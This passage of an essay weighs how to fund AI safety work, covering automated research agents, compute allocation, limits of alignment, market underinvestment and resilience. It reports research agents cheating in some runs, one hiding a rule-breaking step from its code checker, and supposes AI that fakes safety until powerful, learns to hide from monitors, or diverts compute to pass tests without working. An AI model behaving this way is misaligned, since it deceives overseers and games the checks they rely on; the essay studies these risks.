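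The agents' top methods beat the untrained model on all ten faults, in tests the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in AI usage, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the computers on which they trained the models.

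These results are good evidence that more money can reduce faults that have reliable tests. A takeover would more likely involve a fault with no reliable test, such as a system that pretends to be safe until it has enough power to stop. The monitors also found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent hid a rule-breaking step from the system checking its code. Researchers could exclude those runs because the rules were fixed and they could read the code. In research where people struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one, similar cheating could falsely assure them that a system is safe.

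### Moving computing power into safety

Gan's model gives a much more hopeful picture of what safety research could do about a catastrophe, but it assumes the effect a funder would want to measure. He imagines a laboratory that takes 18 months to go from an AI that can write software on its own to one that outperforms top human experts. The laboratory uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers.

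A laboratory can reduce the probability of losing control of AI from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, by moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the period. Early research helps most because its findings protect people for the rest of the period.

Both results amount to removing about half the danger. If *H* is the danger accumulated over the 18 months, then

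**probability of catastrophe = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)**

A fall from 75% to 51% means *H* drops from 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25% to 14% means it drops from 0.29 to 0.15. The effect is this large because Gan assumes that safety knowledge strongly reduces danger. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year of American GDP removes only a quarter of the risk.

The model is more useful for deciding where the computing power should come from. Taking it from customers keeps development on schedule, while taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for the finished system. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers is better if they would get more than 63.5% of the computing power once development ends. But if the laboratory already devotes more than about 64% to capability research, taking it from that research is better,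 because the cut causes less delay.

### Does alignment have to be solvable?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) argues that people should stop treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once and for all. It makes three claims.

**Alignment has no fixed target.** People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may change them. If a system gradually persuades people to let AI make more decisions, it can come to match their values without having improved.

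Nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program will always behave as intended. Monitoring a system while it runs also has limits, and training the system against a monitor can teach it to hide what it is doing. Even a system that fails only once in a million actions will fail a thousand times a day if it takes a billion actions a day.

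**It would not be enough.** Many well-behaved systems can still cause harm together, through competition or through their effects on institutions.

The claim about guarantees matters less for a budget than the paper's title suggests. The proofs concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems and that alignment is an important way to control risk. A funder doesn't need a guarantee, because research that lowered the chance of takeover from 5% to 4.99% would save hundreds of thousands of expected lives without solving alignment. The claim is a much stronger objection to a plan to pause AI until researchers have solved alignment and then build it without further precautions.

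The claim that alignment would not be enough matters more for how to divide the money. It supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that people could lose control even if every system did what its owner asked. Großmann recommends political and institutional work alongside technical research.

### Why companies may spend too little

A company compares the cost of safety research with its own losses from a disaster. Suppose a laboratory is worth $1 trillion, and $1 billion of research would cut the chance of a disaster that destroys it by 0.01 percentage points. The research would be worth only $100 million to shareholders, so on financial grounds alone they would not pay for it, even if it would save 820,000 lives in expectation. It would be worth the same to them whether that disaster killed 1% of humanity or everyone, because they cannot lose more than the whole company.

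The problem can arise with much smaller harms. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers. The supplier can make the system safer, but it then has to bargain over its fee and the agencies keep some of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the whole industry. The agencies, because they compete, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. In the model, minimum safety standards raise investment, though very strict ones could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where customers would have even less chance to notice a fault and demand a remedy.

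In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) looks at harm that spreads across the economy. Firms give computing power to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work. The more the agents divert, the more likely all firms are to suffer a common loss.

Market prices restrain the AI agents to some extent. When the agents do less useful work, firms need fewer workers alongside them, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it, because they care partly about profit. But the risk of a common loss weakens this restraint, because it lowers expected profits without changing the reward for cheating the test.

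Each investor treats the common risk as given, since one firm's AI barely changes it. Together they may install too much AI, and everyone could be better off if they all cut back slightly. Pinter also finds that spending more on checking the agents does not always help. If every firm checks more, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. A small coordinated shift of money from buying AI to checking it can still leave people better off. These results depend on how the economy works, and in a version with two industries, the market can install too little AI in one of them.

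Both papers are theoretical, so they show how underinvestment could happen but don't measure how large it is. They give donors a reason to look for work that helps people who will never pay the laboratory for it. If a company would have funded a project anyway to improve its product, a grant for that project mostly saves the company money.

### Matching the work to the worry

| Main worry | Work it favours | Why | Main doubt |
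|---|---|---|---|
| Limited disasters | Reliability tests, monitoring, incident response, protection of hospitals and power grids | People can still contain the damage and recover | Companies already have commercial reasons to do some of it |
| AI takeover | Alignment research, limits on what a misaligned system can do, independent testing | Prevention matters most because survivors might never regain control | The best results concern faults that researchers can already measure |
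| Gradual disempowerment | Measures of human influence, rules that keep people in charge of critical decisions, international agreements | People could lose control even to aligned systems | Nobody has a concrete plan for the whole problem |
| S-risks | Ways for AI systems to avoid threats and conflict, checks against near misses | A small fall in probability could prevent an enormous loss | Evidence about likelihood and tractability is very thin |

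Some projects fit several rows. A plan for isolating an escaped AI system helps in a limited disaster and might stop an attempted takeover by a fairly weak system. It would do little after a slow transfer of power, because there would be no single system to isolate. Work on institutions could also help prevent a takeover, for instance through an international agreement that gives developers more time to test their systems.

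The work in the last row appears to receive little funding. Macroscopic lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its interests. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and three other organisations invited proposals on the safety of many AI systems interacting, with up to $10 million available. That is about 0.5% of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety this year, and much of it will probably go to problems milder than astronomical suffering. An extra $1 million would increase that fund by a tenth, but total philanthropic spending on AI safety by only about 0.05%. The problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to work on it, so a funder would still need some reason to think that research can prevent conflicts between AI systems.

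### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put far more money into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand disasters and recover from them. They see AI mainly as an amplifier of existing dangers, such as pandemics, cyberattacks and the decay of institutions. Governments neglected these dangers long before AI made them worse. According to a report published shortly before Covid-19, preparing adequately for pandemics would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries, but governments did not pay for it. Even at $1 for everyone alive, that would be $8.2 billion a year, more than four times what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

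Resilience helps whatever the cause of the harm. Stocks of protective equipment help against a natural virus, a terrorist's virus and one that an AI system designed. Alignment helps only with the last of these, and only if the system was misaligned. People can also support resilience without agreeing about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the arguments for existential risk from AI, but someone who accepts them could support the same spending.

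The argument against relying on resilience alone is that it works best when people remain in charge of the recovery, and after a takeover the AI systems could prevent survivors from rebuilding. Someone who gives takeover a substantial probability therefore has reason to fund prevention as well, even if most AI disasters would be smaller.

An invented example shows how the choice depends on tractability. Suppose spending $100 million on resilience cuts one percentage point from the chance of a disaster that would kill 1 million people, which saves 10,000 expected lives. Suppose spending the same sum on alignment cuts 0.001 percentage points from the chance of a takeover that would kill half of humanity, which saves 41,000. Alignment is the better choice unless its effect is less than about a quarter of what the example assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything in this calculation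 except the 0.001, because they consider the routes to takeover too speculative to support such a number.

Some spending makes sense without settling the disagreement. Securing a hospital network against criminals also makes it harder for a misaligned agent to enter, so a funder can pay for better computer security without first deciding whether criminals or misaligned AI are the greater danger.
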